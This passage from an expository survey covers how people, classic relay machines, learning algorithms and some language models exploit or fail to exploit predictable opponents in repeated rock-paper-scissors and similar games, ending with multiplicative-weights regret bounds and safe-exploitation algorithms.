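| Repeats the last move 20% of the time, plays each other move 40% | The move that the opponent's last move beats | 0.2 per round |
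| Always repeats after a win | The move that beats the opponent's last move | 1 after each such win |
| Always changes after a loss, to either other move equally often | The move that beats your own last move | 0.5 after each such loss |

An edge of 0.1 per round yields 10 stakes on average over 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 8, so it will often be hard to distinguish from luck. Exploiting the preference for rock yields less than 8 stakes on average over 225 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 12.

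Brockbank and Vul (2020), in *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, looked for such edges in 58 pairs of students, with each pair playing 300 rounds. On average, the winner finished 19.3 wins ahead, compared with an expected 11.3 if both had played randomly. This result would fit a real edge of about 0.05 or 0.06 wins per round in a typical pair. The leads grew steadily rather than in streaks, which suggests that the winners were exploiting stable biases.

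Brockbank and Vul then calculated how much a perfect opponent could have won. For each possible recent history x, such as the player's last two moves, they took the probability p(i | x) of each next move i and found the response j with the highest average result, where v(i, j) is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss:

max over j of the sum over i of p(i | x) × v(i, j).

Averaging this over the histories gives the possible gain per round. Players' choices depended more on their own previous moves than on their opponents'. The history that best predicted their next move combined the last result with the player's last change of move. The possible gains were much larger than the leads players typically achieved.

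Part of that gap arises because the method finds the best response to a player's recorded choices and then scores it on those same choices. Over 300 rounds, even a perfectly random player would appear to give up about 15 wins by choosing some moves more often than others, and about 44 if the best response is chosen separately for each of nine possible histories. The students were predictable, but less so than the raw calculation suggests.

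### Language models

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave Zhang and colleagues' game to six language models from 2024 or early 2025: GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI), Claude 3.5 and 3.7 (Anthropic), and DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Like the people, the models used the three moves about equally, although the equilibrium strategy is to play paper half the time. Their choices depended on the last result in 63 of 126 cases (50%), compared with 36 of the 90 people (40%). The true difference may be larger, because the models' matches lasted only 50 rounds, half as long as the people's, and dependence is harder to detect in shorter matches.

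The models' habits were also more uniform. After a loss, GPT-4o and o1 more than 70 per cent of the time chose the move that would have won the previous round. If they split their remaining choices evenly, an opponent who noticed this pattern could gain, on average, at least 0.55 of a stake under ordinary scoring in each round after the model lost.

Zheng and colleagues also set the models against two simple programs that followed their rules 80 per cent of the time after a win or loss. The first repeated its move after a win, and after a loss played the move that beats its own previous move. The models finished 4.5 wins ahead of it on average, though a player who knew the rule could expect to finish about 30 ahead over 50 rounds. The second repeated its move after a loss, and after a win played the move that its own previous move beats. The models finished 6.4 wins behind it, whereas people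 beat both programs.

How the models play after losing can explain much of this difference. Suppose a model plays rock, loses to paper, and then plays scissors. The first program usually repeats paper and loses, while the second usually switches to rock and wins.

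## Whether people exploit opponents who play predictably

A player normally has to notice a predictable opponent's pattern before exploiting it. Researchers have measured how well people do this by having them play computers that follow one rule for a whole match. People often beat these computers, but their winnings depend heavily on the kind of pattern and vary widely from person to person.

### Opponents who favour one action

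Shachat and Swarthout had 102 undergraduates play 200 rounds of Pursue-Evade, in which both players choose Left two-thirds of the time in equilibrium. Half the students played as Row and half as Column. Each faced a computer that chose Left at a fixed rate, from 19 to 91 per cent depending on the student. The students knew that they would face the same opponent throughout, but not that it was a computer or that its rate was fixed. Their screens listed every past round, and each point was worth ten cents.

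Whenever the computer's rate differs from two-thirds, one action is the best response in every round. In the last 100 rounds, 35 of the 51 Row players and 34 of the 51 Column players clearly leaned towards one action, choosing Left more than 75 or fewer than 41 times. On average, students earned significantly more than the equilibrium payoff when the computer's rate was more than about fifteen percentage points from equilibrium.

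Shachat and Swarthout list how often each student chose each action overall, which lets us estimate the students' gains. Eighteen Row players faced a computer that played Left in less than half the rounds, and they chose Right, the best response, 84 per cent of the time. Playing Right at that rate would earn about 1.18 points per round on average, compared with 0.67 for equilibrium play and 1.33 for always playing Right. By this estimate, the students took more than three-quarters of the possible gain over equilibrium play, even counting the rounds in which they were still learning.

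Seven other Row players faced a computer that played Left about 75 per cent of the time. Their best response was always to play Left, but they played Left only 58 per cent of the time. They would have earned about 0.02 points more per round by ignoring the opponent and playing the equilibrium strategy.

Column players differed even more. One player, facing a computer that played Left 54 per cent of the time, chose Left in all 200 rounds and lost 108 points, whereas an equilibrium player would expect to lose 133. Another, facing a computer that played Left 51 per cent of the time, chose Left in only 56 per cent of rounds, a mix that would lose about 143 points. But the first player's success is poor evidence of learning, because this player chose Left from the first round, before there was any record to learn from. Caution could explain the choice, since Column can lose at most 1 point by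 playing Left but 2 by playing Right.

All the Column players leaned towards Right when the computer's rate of Left was above 80 per cent, but they did not all lean towards Left until that rate fell below 35 per cent. The payoffs explain part of this difference. Column can gain up to 0.02 points per round for each percentage point of Left above the equilibrium rate, but only half as much for each percentage point below it. The possible gain is therefore about 0.27 points per round at 80 per cent and 0.32 at 35 per cent.

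### Which patterns people can find

Other opponents play every move equally often but in a predictable order, such as repeating rock, paper, scissors, so counting their moves does not help predict the next one.

Brockbank and Vul (2024), in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, tested patterns of this kind by having 217 students play 300 rounds each against one of seven bots. Each bot made the move its rule required 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two moves 5 per cent of the time, so a student who knew the rule could win 90 per cent of rounds.

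Four of the bots based each move on a single earlier move. Two cycled through rock, paper and scissors, in opposite directions. The third usually copied the student's last move, and the fourth usually played the move that would have beaten it. Students found these patterns quickly and exploited them for most of the match. Their average win rates against the four bots ranged from 59.1 to 66.5 per cent.

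Two more bots chose each move according to whether they had won, lost or tied the previous round. One repeated its move after a win, switched after a loss to the move that beats its last one, and switched after a tie to the move that its last one beats. The other used a different set of three responses. Students won only 41.3 and 39.7 per cent of rounds against these bots, and didn't do better than chance until the last 100 rounds. Even then, their win rate was significantly above a third only after ties. This may be because both players make the same move in a tie, which leaves less to keep track of.

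The seventh bot's choice also depended on how it had last changed its move, which gave it nine situations to respond to. Students won 34.1 per cent of rounds against it, about what they would have won by choosing at random.

*Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* tested simple cycles over shorter periods. In each of its two experiments, 40 people played two blocks of 90 rounds against a computer that followed a cycle 70 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random. Since a random choice also fits the cycle a third of the time, a player who knew the rule could win about 80 per cent of rounds.

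| Opponent's rule | Rounds | People's average win rate | Win rate if they knew the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on one earlier move (four bots) | 300 | 59–67% | 90% |
| Depends on the last result and the bot's last move (two bots) | 300 | 40–41% | 90% |
| Also depends on how the bot last changed its move (one bot) | 300 | 34% | 90% |
| Cycles, but less reliably (two experiments) | Two blocks of 90 | 47–49% | About 80% |

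Individual results varied widely around the averages in the last row. Of the 80 people in the two experiments, 35 won significantly more than a third of rounds in both blocks, 27 did so in one block and 18 in neither. Those who failed played more or less at random. Paying ten pence per point in some blocks of the second experiment made no detectable difference.

People also made the best response more often after winning (60 per cent of the time) than after drawing (50 per cent) or losing (43 per cent). People win more often once they have found the pattern, which probably explains part of the gap between wins and losses. It does not explain the gap between draws and losses, which were about equally common. The difficulty of choosing between two new moves does not explain that gap either, since in the second experiment the best response to a loss was to repeat the losing move. Losing itself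 may make people worse at applying what they have learned.

Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021), in *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, found that people can do well against a predictable opponent without understanding it. They tested 196 people over 100 rounds against the two programs that Zheng and colleagues later used with language models. The participants knew they were playing a computer but did not know its rule. They were probably more attentive than most online volunteers, because the researchers excluded 129 others for failing an attention check.

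Both programs chose at random after a tie. The one that usually repeated its move after a win finished an average of 4.7 wins behind its human opponents, and the one that usually repeated its move after a loss finished 19.1 wins behind. Someone who knew either rule could expect to finish about 61 wins ahead.

The second program was easier to beat because a common habit, repeating a winning move, worked against it. If a person beat rock with paper, the program would usually play rock again, so repeating paper usually won again. Someone who repeated every winning move and chose at random after losses and ties would finish about 44 wins ahead on average without knowing anything about the program. The participants often repeated winning moves, but they did not reliably choose the right new move when the best response required a change. This suggests that much of their success came from a habit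 that happened to work against this program.

These results help explain why the conditional responses described earlier can persist in matches between people. The students had trouble exploiting such responses even from bots that used them 90 per cent of the time, and people follow their own much less consistently.

### Two and a half million Facebook matches

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a Facebook rock-paper-scissors application in which players could study their opponents before choosing. *Behavior in Strategic Settings* (Batzilis, Jaffe, Levitt and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2,636,417 matches played between May and August 2007. The first player to win two throws won the match. Before each match, players saw how often the opponent had chosen each move, on first throws and overall, and every throw from the opponent's last five matches.

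Batzilis and colleagues focused on the first throw of each match, because later throws might also depend on the ones before them. Players used information about their opponents' past opening throws. They chose paper 47 per cent of the time against opponents who had opened with rock in more than 42 per cent of earlier matches, but only 27 per cent of the time against those who had done so in less than a quarter.

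Experienced players, meaning those with at least 100 matches, gained a small advantage by using the information. They won 34.66 per cent of first throws and lost 33.17 per cent. The real stakes were points, but at one dollar per throw they would have gained about 1.5 cents per throw. Equilibrium play would have gained nothing on average.

| Way of choosing the first throw | Wins | Losses | Average gain per dollar staked |
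|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Experienced players' own choices | 34.7% | 33.2% | 1.5 cents |
| Best response to the opponent's record | 35.1% | 32.6% | 2.5 cents |
| Best response to a statistical prediction of the opponent's throw | 41.7% | 27.4% | 14.3 cents |
| Best response to an opponent who best responds to your own record | 42.7% | 27.7% | 14.9 cents |

The profit of 1.5 cents is too consistent across 1.5 million throws to be luck, but few players could have noticed it. Experienced players averaged 192 matches in the data. A player who bet a dollar on the first throw of each of those matches would gain about $2.90 on average, with a standard deviation of about $11.

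Batzilis and colleagues estimated how much a best responder could have won. To avoid inflating the estimate, they used half the data to learn how players reacted to records, then predicted throws in the other half. The estimated gain was 14.3 cents, almost ten times what experienced players achieved.

Most of the difference came from anticipating how opponents would react to one's own record, which few players did. An opponent's record was not much help in predicting their next move, since only 18 per cent of experienced players used the three moves in significantly unequal proportions. Opponents' reactions to the record they saw were more predictable. If your record contains a lot of rock, your opponent is more likely to play paper, so scissors is your best reply. In level-k reasoning, responding to the opponent's record is level 1 and expecting the opponent to respond to yours is level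 2. About 63 per cent of experienced players showed significant signs of level-1 play, but only 12 per cent showed signs of level 2.

A likely reason is that the application showed players their opponents' records but not their own. To play at level 2, players had to remember or write down their own past throws. Brockbank and Vul's results support this explanation, because students readily exploited the two bots that reacted to the student's last move, which was easy to remember. However, the Facebook data cannot show how many players would have played at level 2 if they had seen their own records.

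The profit of experienced players doesn't show that practice made them better, because players chose how long to continue. The median player played only five matches, and people who enjoyed the game or won early may have been more likely to keep playing. Batzilis and colleagues' estimates allow a rough check. When an opponent's share of scissors on past first throws was 17.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), players who never reached 100 matches were 4.2 points more likely to play rock. Those who later reached 100 were already 6.9 points more likely to do so during their first 100 matches, and 9.4 points more likely afterwards. So regular players became more responsive, but they had some of their advantage before they had much experience. Their profit came from less experienced opponents, since wins and losses must balance across all players.

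### Three rules for learning from past rounds

Economists have proposed several rules for how players use the history of a game to make their next choice. Three of the best known are fictitious play, reinforcement learning and experience-weighted attraction.

In fictitious play, a player assumes that the opponent will keep using each action in the same proportions as before, and best responds to those proportions. Suppose Column in Pursue-Evade has played Right, Left, Right and Right. Row then expects Right with probability 3/4. Left would earn Row 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 on average and Right would earn 3/4 × 2 = 1.5, so Row plays Right. In the Facebook game, best responding to the opponent's record is fictitious play.

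A weighted version can give older rounds less weight. After each round, the player multiplies all earlier counts by a number φ between 0 and 1, then adds 1 for the action just seen. If φ is 1, every round counts equally, and if it is 0, only the latest round counts.

Shachat and Swarthout fitted a noisy form of this rule to each of their students. The median estimate of φ was about 0.85 for both Row and Column players. At that value, all the past rounds together carry only as much weight as six or seven recent ones. From so few rounds, a player can hardly tell an opponent who plays Left 75 per cent of the time from one who plays it two-thirds of the time. This would help explain why students missed small biases even though the full record was on their screens. The estimates ranged from 0.46, equivalent to a memory of about two rounds, to slightly above 1, so differences in memory could also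 explain some of the differences between students.

In reinforcement learning, players keep a score, called an attraction, for each of their own actions. After every round, they add their payoff to the score of the action they chose, and they tend to choose actions with higher scores. They need not think about the opponent. If Row plays Left and Column plays Right, Row gets 0, so neither of Row's scores rises. A player using fictitious play would also treat Column's move as evidence that Right will earn 2.

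Experience-weighted attraction, described by Camerer, Ho and Chong in *Behavioural Game Theory*, combines the two approaches. It gives full weight to the payoff a player received and a weight of δ, usually between 0 and 1, to the payoffs the player would have received from other actions. The attraction of action j after round t is

A_j(t) = [φ × N(t−1) × A_j(t−1) + w_j × π_j(t)] / N(t).

Here π_j(t) is what action j earned or would have earned in that round, and w_j is 1 for the chosen action and δ for the others. N(t) measures accumulated experience. It starts at 1 and changes according to

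N(t) = φ × (1 − κ) × N(t−1) + 1.

When κ is 0, attractions are weighted averages of past payoffs, and when κ is 1, they are running totals. The player then chooses action j with probability

e^(λA_j) / (the sum of e^(λA_k) over all actions k).

If λ is 0, the player ignores the attractions and chooses at random. As λ grows, the player becomes more likely to choose the action with the highest attraction.

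Setting δ to 0 gives reinforcement learning. Setting δ to 1 and κ to 0 gives weighted fictitious play, apart from the random element in the final choice. The formula has no separate term for beliefs about the opponent, but it is equivalent because the average of what an action would have earned against the opponent's past moves equals its expected payoff if those moves recur in the same proportions. In the example where Row plays Left and misses a payoff of 2, Right receives a credit of 2 under fictitious play, 0 under reinforcement learning, and 1 under experience-weighted attraction with δ at one half.

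Camerer and colleagues report that researchers have fitted this combined model to about 40 data sets. It often predicted choices better than either of the simpler rules, but reinforcement learning did equally well in games with mixed equilibria. In one test on such games, Camerer and colleagues fitted the models to 70 per cent of the players and predicted the choices of the rest. The choice that the combined model rated most likely was correct 36 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for weighted fictitious play, 33 per cent for a version of reinforcement learning, and 35 per cent for quantal response equilibrium, which involves no learning. Random guessing would have been correct 21 per cent of the time. Learning models therefore added little to predictions of individual choices in these games.

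All three rules also miss patterns that people find easy, such as an opponent cycling through the moves, if they keep scores only for rock, paper and scissors. They could learn this pattern by instead keeping scores for "repeat my last move" and for each way of changing that move. Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that strategies may depend on past rounds, but they usually apply their model to the moves available in a single round.

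### Whether learning rules give better advice than equilibrium

A theory can predict people's choices well without helping them choose better. Camerer and colleagues therefore also judge a theory by its "economic value", which is how much more people would have earned by best responding to its forecasts. In each round, they use the theory to forecast the other players' choices from the history so far. They then calculate what the best response to that forecast would have earned against the others' actual choices, and compare this with what the person earned.

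In matching pennies, Pursue-Evade and ordinary rock-paper-scissors, following equilibrium advice would raise the earnings of people who are earning less than the value of the game and lower the earnings of people who are earning more.

In the Facebook results, fictitious play would have gained 2.5 cents per dollar. The average player broke even, so following its advice would have earned them 2.5 cents more, and an experienced player about 1 cent more. Equilibrium advice would have gained the average player nothing and cost an experienced player 1.5 cents. The comparison for experienced players is approximate, because the figure for fictitious play covers everyone's opponents and not only theirs. Advice to play at level 2 would have been worth far more than either, about 15 cents to the average player.

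In Shachat and Swarthout's experiment, the 18 Row players who faced a strong bias towards Right would have earned about half a point less per round by following equilibrium advice. The seven who faced a computer playing Left 75 per cent of the time would have earned about 0.02 points more per round by following it, because their play leaned towards the wrong action. Fictitious play with a perfect memory would have earned those seven even more, about 0.07 points per round above equilibrium play over 200 rounds, despite some early mistakes.

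The students would have done worse against the cycling bots if they had followed either kind of advice. They won about 60 per cent of rounds or more by attending to the order of the moves. An equilibrium player wins a third of rounds, and fictitious play based on counts of rock, paper and scissors would do no better.

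## What happens when the opponent learns back

The bots in those experiments kept to their rules no matter how badly they lost. People and learning programs can change their play when they are losing. This makes them riskier to exploit, because a best response to their pattern is itself a pattern that they can learn to exploit.

The rock-paper-scissors player who repeats the last move 40 per cent of the time loses 0.1 of a stake per round to an exploiter who always plays what beats that move. But the player also knows the last move, and can use it to predict what the exploiter will do. If the player has just played rock, the exploiter will play paper, and scissors will win. A player who notices this can win every round until the exploiter notices in turn. Each of those rounds costs the exploiter as much as ten rounds of exploitation earned.

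### Two machines from the 1950s

David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories each built a relay machine to play matching pennies against their colleagues. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how the machines worked.

Hagelbarger's machine always played as the Matcher. Before each round it checked whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last round. For each of the eight possible situations, it kept a counter that rose by one whenever repeating would have won and fell by one whenever changing would have won. The counter stopped at +3 and −3, so a few recent rounds could outweigh an old habit. The machine also recorded its last two results in each situation. If it had won both times, it followed the counter. If it had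 won once, it followed the counter with a probability of three-quarters, and if it had lost both times, it chose at random.

In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019), the machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3 per cent. That is far too many to be luck over so many rounds, but the machine gained only about 0.065 of a stake per round. An average opponent would still have finished ahead in about 22 per cent of 100-round matches. Opponents could have removed the machine's edge by tossing a coin to choose each move.

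Shannon's machine used about half as many relays. It sorted rounds into the same kind of eight situations, seen from the opponent's side, and stored only what the opponent had done the last two times in each. According to Shannon's 1953 memo, quoted in Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), if the opponent had repeated their choice both times, or changed it both times, the machine predicted they would do so again, and otherwise it chose at random.

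Anyone who knew this rule could use it to beat the machine. After doing the same thing twice in some situation, the player does the opposite the third time and is certain to win. The last two entries in the machine's memory now differ, so the machine chooses at random the next time that situation comes up. In that round the player repeats the last choice, so that the two entries match again and the next win is certain. Half the rounds are then certain wins and half are coin tosses, so the player wins 75 per cent overall. This is hard to do during a game because the player has to remember two past choices for each of eight situations.

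Shannon's machine beat Hagelbarger's by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games, with a third machine acting as umpire. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software, and Shannon's design won an average of 55.8 rounds out of 100. Shannon's simpler memory may have helped because it adapted faster. Once Hagelbarger's counter reached +3, it needed three contrary results to return to zero, whereas two were enough to reverse Shannon's prediction.

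More memory can help if a program uses it well. Breazu and colleagues' own program searched the whole match for earlier stretches that resembled the latest rounds, and predicted that the opponent would repeat what it had done then. It won 54.6% of rounds against Hagelbarger's design and 57.3% against Shannon's.

### Three hundred rounds against a learning program

In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (Arai, Jacob and colleagues, 2025), volunteers played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors online against a program that predicted their next move from both players' last two moves and updated itself after every round. Of 1,370 volunteers, 298 finished the match and seemed to be paying attention. On average, these 298 lost 15.4 more rounds than they won, whereas equilibrium play would have broken even.

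That loss is about 0.05 of a stake per round, close to what Hagelbarger's colleagues lost. The average loss among everyone who finished was probably larger, because the researchers excluded people who took less than 0.6 seconds per round, and they tended to do badly.

The players' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28.1, about twice what luck alone would produce. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, about three players in ten finished ahead of the program. After allowing for luck, roughly a quarter of all the players would have had a real edge over it, and they would have done worse on average by playing the equilibrium strategy.

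Arai and colleagues think people defend themselves by changing their habits abruptly. They checked each player's record for 54 simple rules, such as repeating a move after a win or playing paper after the opponent plays rock. The average player followed hardly any of these rules more often than chance over the whole match, but many players followed one almost perfectly for a short stretch and then dropped it. Players' results improved sharply around these apparent changes, as one would expect if the program was still responding to the old habit.

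Simulated players that switched between rules showed the same jump. Simulated players that chose at random showed few apparent changes, and almost no jump once the researchers had collected enough of these changes. The exact timing of the changes is less reliable, because the method often detected changes that the simulated rule-switchers had not made.

Brockbank and Vul had found that leads between human players grew steadily, without the streaks that such changes might produce. Arai and colleagues suggest that the effect is easier to see against a program because a program learns in the same way throughout the match. Switching rules helped players recover only briefly, and the average player still lost. Against an opponent that learns, switching protects a player better than keeping one habit but less well than choosing at random.

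### When people beat learning programs

Some learning programs are easy to beat. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) reviews two experiments in which people played against fictitious play, a rule that best responds to how often the opponent has chosen each move in the past. In David Messick's experiment (1967), people earned well above the value of the game, and they earned even more when the program used only the last five rounds. In Giorgio Coricelli's experiment (2001), which used O'Neill's card game, people won more often against the program than people usually do against each other.

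Fictitious play is vulnerable because anyone who keeps the same tally can predict its moves. Suppose a Matcher has shown heads ten times and tails ten times. A Mismatcher program using fictitious play then tosses a coin. If the Matcher shows heads, heads leads the tally, so the program will show tails next. The Matcher shows tails too, wins, and evens up the tally. By repeating this, the Matcher wins 75 per cent of rounds on average. The program doesn't detect the pattern because its tally stays almost even.

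Programs that look for patterns in the order of play should be harder to fool. In *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games*, Spiliopoulos (2008) had people play 100 rounds against each of three programs designed to exploit common human habits. People adapted by choosing more randomly against programs that could detect longer patterns, and by using win-stay, lose-shift much less against a program built to exploit it. A later analysis, *Strategic adaptation of humans playing computer algorithms in a repeated constant-sum game* (Spiliopoulos, 2013), found that players changed both how often they chose each action and how they responded to recent rounds.

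According to Shachat and Swarthout, people could generally exploit Spiliopoulos's programs, even though the programs played the equilibrium mix in 20 per cent of rounds, which made them less predictable. But people can be slow to adapt. In a 1962 experiment that Shachat and Swarthout also describe, Bernhardt Lieberman played the equilibrium for 100 rounds and then switched to an even mix without telling his subjects. The subjects made the best response about 20 per cent of the time just after the switch and about 70 per cent of the time 100 rounds later.

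Shachat and Swarthout's own experiment used programs that learned by reinforcement or by experience-weighted attraction, with settings estimated from matches between people. Sixty people played Pursue-Evade and 24 played Gamble-Safe. They played each other for 23 rounds before the computer secretly took over, as in the later experiment with an equilibrium-playing computer.

The programs detected people's biases but gained nothing from them. In Pursue-Evade, people on average did slightly better than the value of the game, in both roles and against both programs. The table compares these results with the two earlier ones in which people lost. Stakes and Pursue-Evade points are not directly comparable.

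| People's opponent | Game | People's average result per round, relative to the value |
|---|---|---|
| Hagelbarger's machine | Matching pennies | −0.065 stakes |
| Arai and colleagues' program | Rock-paper-scissors | −0.051 stakes |
| Experience-weighted attraction, as Column | Pursue-Evade | +0.054 points |
| Reinforcement learning, as Column | Pursue-Evade | +0.016 points |
| Either program, as Row | Pursue-Evade | +0.027 points |

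Only the gain of 0.054 differed significantly from what people earned against other people, and Shachat and Swarthout attribute it to the program's cautious way of choosing rather than to superior play. When two actions seem about equally good, the program plays each half the time, and it moves only a little towards whichever seems better. But Column needs to play Left two-thirds of the time to guarantee the value. If Row plays Left half the time, Column's best response is to play Left always, which would hold Row to 0.5 points per round. A program that moves only from 50 to 60 per cent Left lets Row average 0.70, compared with 0.67 under equilibrium play.

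The same caution hurt the reinforcement learner in Gamble-Safe. Against one person who played Safe in every round, the learner made the best response only about 70 per cent of the time. As Row, the learner averaged 0.90 points per round, although always playing Safe would have guaranteed it 1.

### Learning from rewards and learning about the opponent

The influence model is a learning rule that extends fictitious play by having players also consider how their own choices will affect the opponent. For example, a Matcher who uses this rule and has just shown heads expects a learning Mismatcher to lean a little more towards tails.

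Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, designed a game in which chasing rewards hurts players. In equilibrium, both players earn the same, and each plays one action a third of the time and the other two-thirds. The largest reward, 100 points, is attached to the action Player 1 should choose more often but the one Player 2 should choose less often, so Player 2 has to resist the more tempting action.

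Sixty-four people played two matches of 100 rounds, each against a different person. Those playing as Player 2 chose the tempting action 48 per cent of the time in the first match and 45 per cent in the second, instead of 33 per cent. Only 15 per cent of them finished ahead of their opponents. In simulations, Player 1 also earned more when both players used the same learning rule, and Player 2 needed a much more sophisticated rule to come out ahead.

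The influence model best described most people's choices. Simpler rules fitted nearly a third of people better, including fewer than 10 per cent for whom reinforcement learning fitted best. Among people playing as Player 2, those whose choices fitted the influence model more closely stayed nearer to equilibrium and fell less far behind Player 1, but they did not earn significantly more points. The game is not constant-sum, so Player 2 can narrow the gap by reducing what Player 1 earns.

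Some of the link between sophisticated learning and equilibrium play may be an artefact, because Griessinger and colleagues measured both from the same choices. A person who keeps choosing the tempting action is far from equilibrium and will also look like a reward learner, however they are reasoning. A further experiment avoids part of this problem by controlling the opponent, with 76 people playing against fictitious play in one match and the influence model in another. Those in the role of Player 1 earned more against fictitious play, the simpler opponent, but the opponent's rule made no detectable difference to those in the role of Player 2.

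### How many steps ahead to think

A player can also reason about an opponent who uses the influence model, and this reasoning can continue without limit. In matching pennies, however, further steps soon return to the original strategy. Tian and colleagues define a level-0 player as one who expects the opponent to repeat their last choice and best responds to it, which is already one step above simply repeating. Each higher level best responds to the level below. At each level, the Matcher and the Mismatcher have the same habit.

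| Level | Resulting habit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Repeat after a win, change after a loss |
| 1 | Change every round |
| 2 | Change after a win, repeat after a loss |
| 3 | Repeat every round |
| 4 | Same as level 0 |

A player one level above the opponent wins every round, but a player three levels above loses every round, because the opponent's level-0 habit is also the level-4 habit, which beats level 3. Thinking further ahead therefore helps only a player who knows how far ahead the opponent is thinking.

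After each round, Tian and colleagues' program updated its estimates of the person's level and of how likely that person was to change levels after a win or a loss. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers. This result does not show that the volunteers were reasoning in levels, since each level amounts to a habit of repeating or changing moves, and a person can have such a habit without thinking about the opponent.

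Simulations suggest that the first two levels of reasoning about an opponent help the most. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) had programs that reasoned at different levels play each other in four competitive games. First-order programs modeled the opponent's goals, and second-order programs also modeled what the opponent believed about them. Both clearly beat programs that reasoned at lower levels, but third-order reasoning added little.

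Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, used simulations to study why evolution has not made people reason more deeply. They found that reasoning more deeply can stop helping even if thinking uses no resources, partly because sophisticated reasoners must learn about simpler opponents before exploiting them, and so never exploit them fully.

People may reason more deeply when their opponent does. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) describes another experiment by de Weerd and colleagues, in which people negotiated repeatedly with a program without knowing what it was. They used second-order reasoning much more often when the program did too.

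## Algorithms that exploit opponents and limit their own losses

Some simple algorithms come close to offering both the guarantee of equilibrium play and the gains from exploiting an opponent's habits. They work without solving the game or having a theory of how the opponent thinks, but they need many rounds.

### Multiplicative weights

The best known of these algorithms is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. The player gives each action a weight, starting at 1, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, the player multiplies every action's weight, including those of the actions not chosen, by

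e^(η × what that action earned or would have earned).

η sets the speed of learning. The algorithm is experience-weighted attraction with perfect memory and full weight on missed payoffs (φ = δ = κ = 1), where η replaces λ.

If η is 0.69 and rock-paper-scissors is scored +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, an action's weight doubles whenever it wins or would have won, and halves whenever it loses or would have lost.

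| Round | Chance of rock, paper, scissors | Opponent plays | Player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | Rock | 0 |
| 2 | 29%, 57%, 14% | Rock | +0.43 |
| 3 | 19%, 76%, 5% | Scissors | −0.57 |
| 4 | 47%, 47%, 6% | Rock | +0.41 |

The player's expected total is 0.27 points. Always playing paper would have earned 2, so the player's regret, the shortfall against the best single action, is 1.73.

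A short argument limits how large the regret can become. Let G be the player's expected total after T rounds and G* the total of the best single action. With n actions, the weights at first add up to n. For payoffs between −1 and +1, each round multiplies their sum by at most e^(η × the player's expected payoff + η²/2), so after T rounds the sum is at most n × e^(ηG + η²T/2). But the sum must be at least as large as the best action's own weight, e^(ηG*). Taking logarithms gives

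G* − G ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2.

The first term is large when η is small, because the player learns slowly, and the second is large when η is large, because the player overreacts to recent rounds. The best compromise is η = √(2 ln n / T), which limits regret to √(2T ln n). For 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, η should be about 0.047, so a win raises an action's weight by about 5 per cent. Regret is then at most 47 points, or 0.047 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the limit falls to 0.015 per round.

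Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) explain in *Best of Both Worlds* that low regret guarantees a minimum payoff. Whatever mix of actions the opponent ends up playing, the best single action against that mix would have averaged at least the value of the game. A player with small regret per round must therefore average almost that value or more. In a symmetric zero-sum game over T rounds, the player risks losing an amount that grows with √T, but can win an amount that grows with T if the opponent plays badly enough.

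If an opponent plays rock 40 per cent of the time and the other moves equally often, always playing paper would earn 100 points on average over 1,000 rounds, and the algorithm is guaranteed to earn at least 53 on average. Over 100 rounds, paper would earn only 10 points and the limit on regret is 15, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed a profit. A profit is guaranteed from about 220 rounds, or about 1,900 against the weaker preference for rock in Dyson and colleagues' experiment, 35.6 per cent.

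### Opponents who know the algorithm

An opponent who knows the player's algorithm can calculate the probability of each move before every round and play the best response. In a constant-sum game the limit on regret still holds, so this opponent can win a total of at most 47 points on average over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

In other games, low regret offers less protection. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, an informed opponent can earn almost the Stackelberg payoff per round against any learner with low regret. The Stackelberg payoff is what the opponent would earn by publicly committing to a mixed strategy and letting the learner best respond. In some games, the opponent can earn more than this against multiplicative weights, and the extra gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

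Multiplicative weights can be exploited because it responds only to each action's total past payoff. An action that did well for a long time keeps a high weight after it stops doing well, and an opponent can set this up deliberately. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) describes a result about repeated auctions in which a seller can take a buyer's entire gain from trade if the buyer bids using this kind of algorithm, whereas a strategic buyer would keep some of it.

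A stricter standard, low swap regret, closes this gap. A player meets it if, for each action they played, they could not have done much better by replacing it with another action in all the rounds where they played it. In the long run, an informed opponent can earn no more per round against such a player than the Stackelberg payoff.

### Limiting the loss further

Some players may not want to risk even 47 points on an opponent who might be unexploitable. In 2015, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm devised algorithms that guarantee an expected total of at least the value of the game. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), these algorithms track the opponent's "gifts", which are mistakes that benefit even an equilibrium player. The player can then use a strategy whose exploitability is no more than the total value of the gifts received so far.

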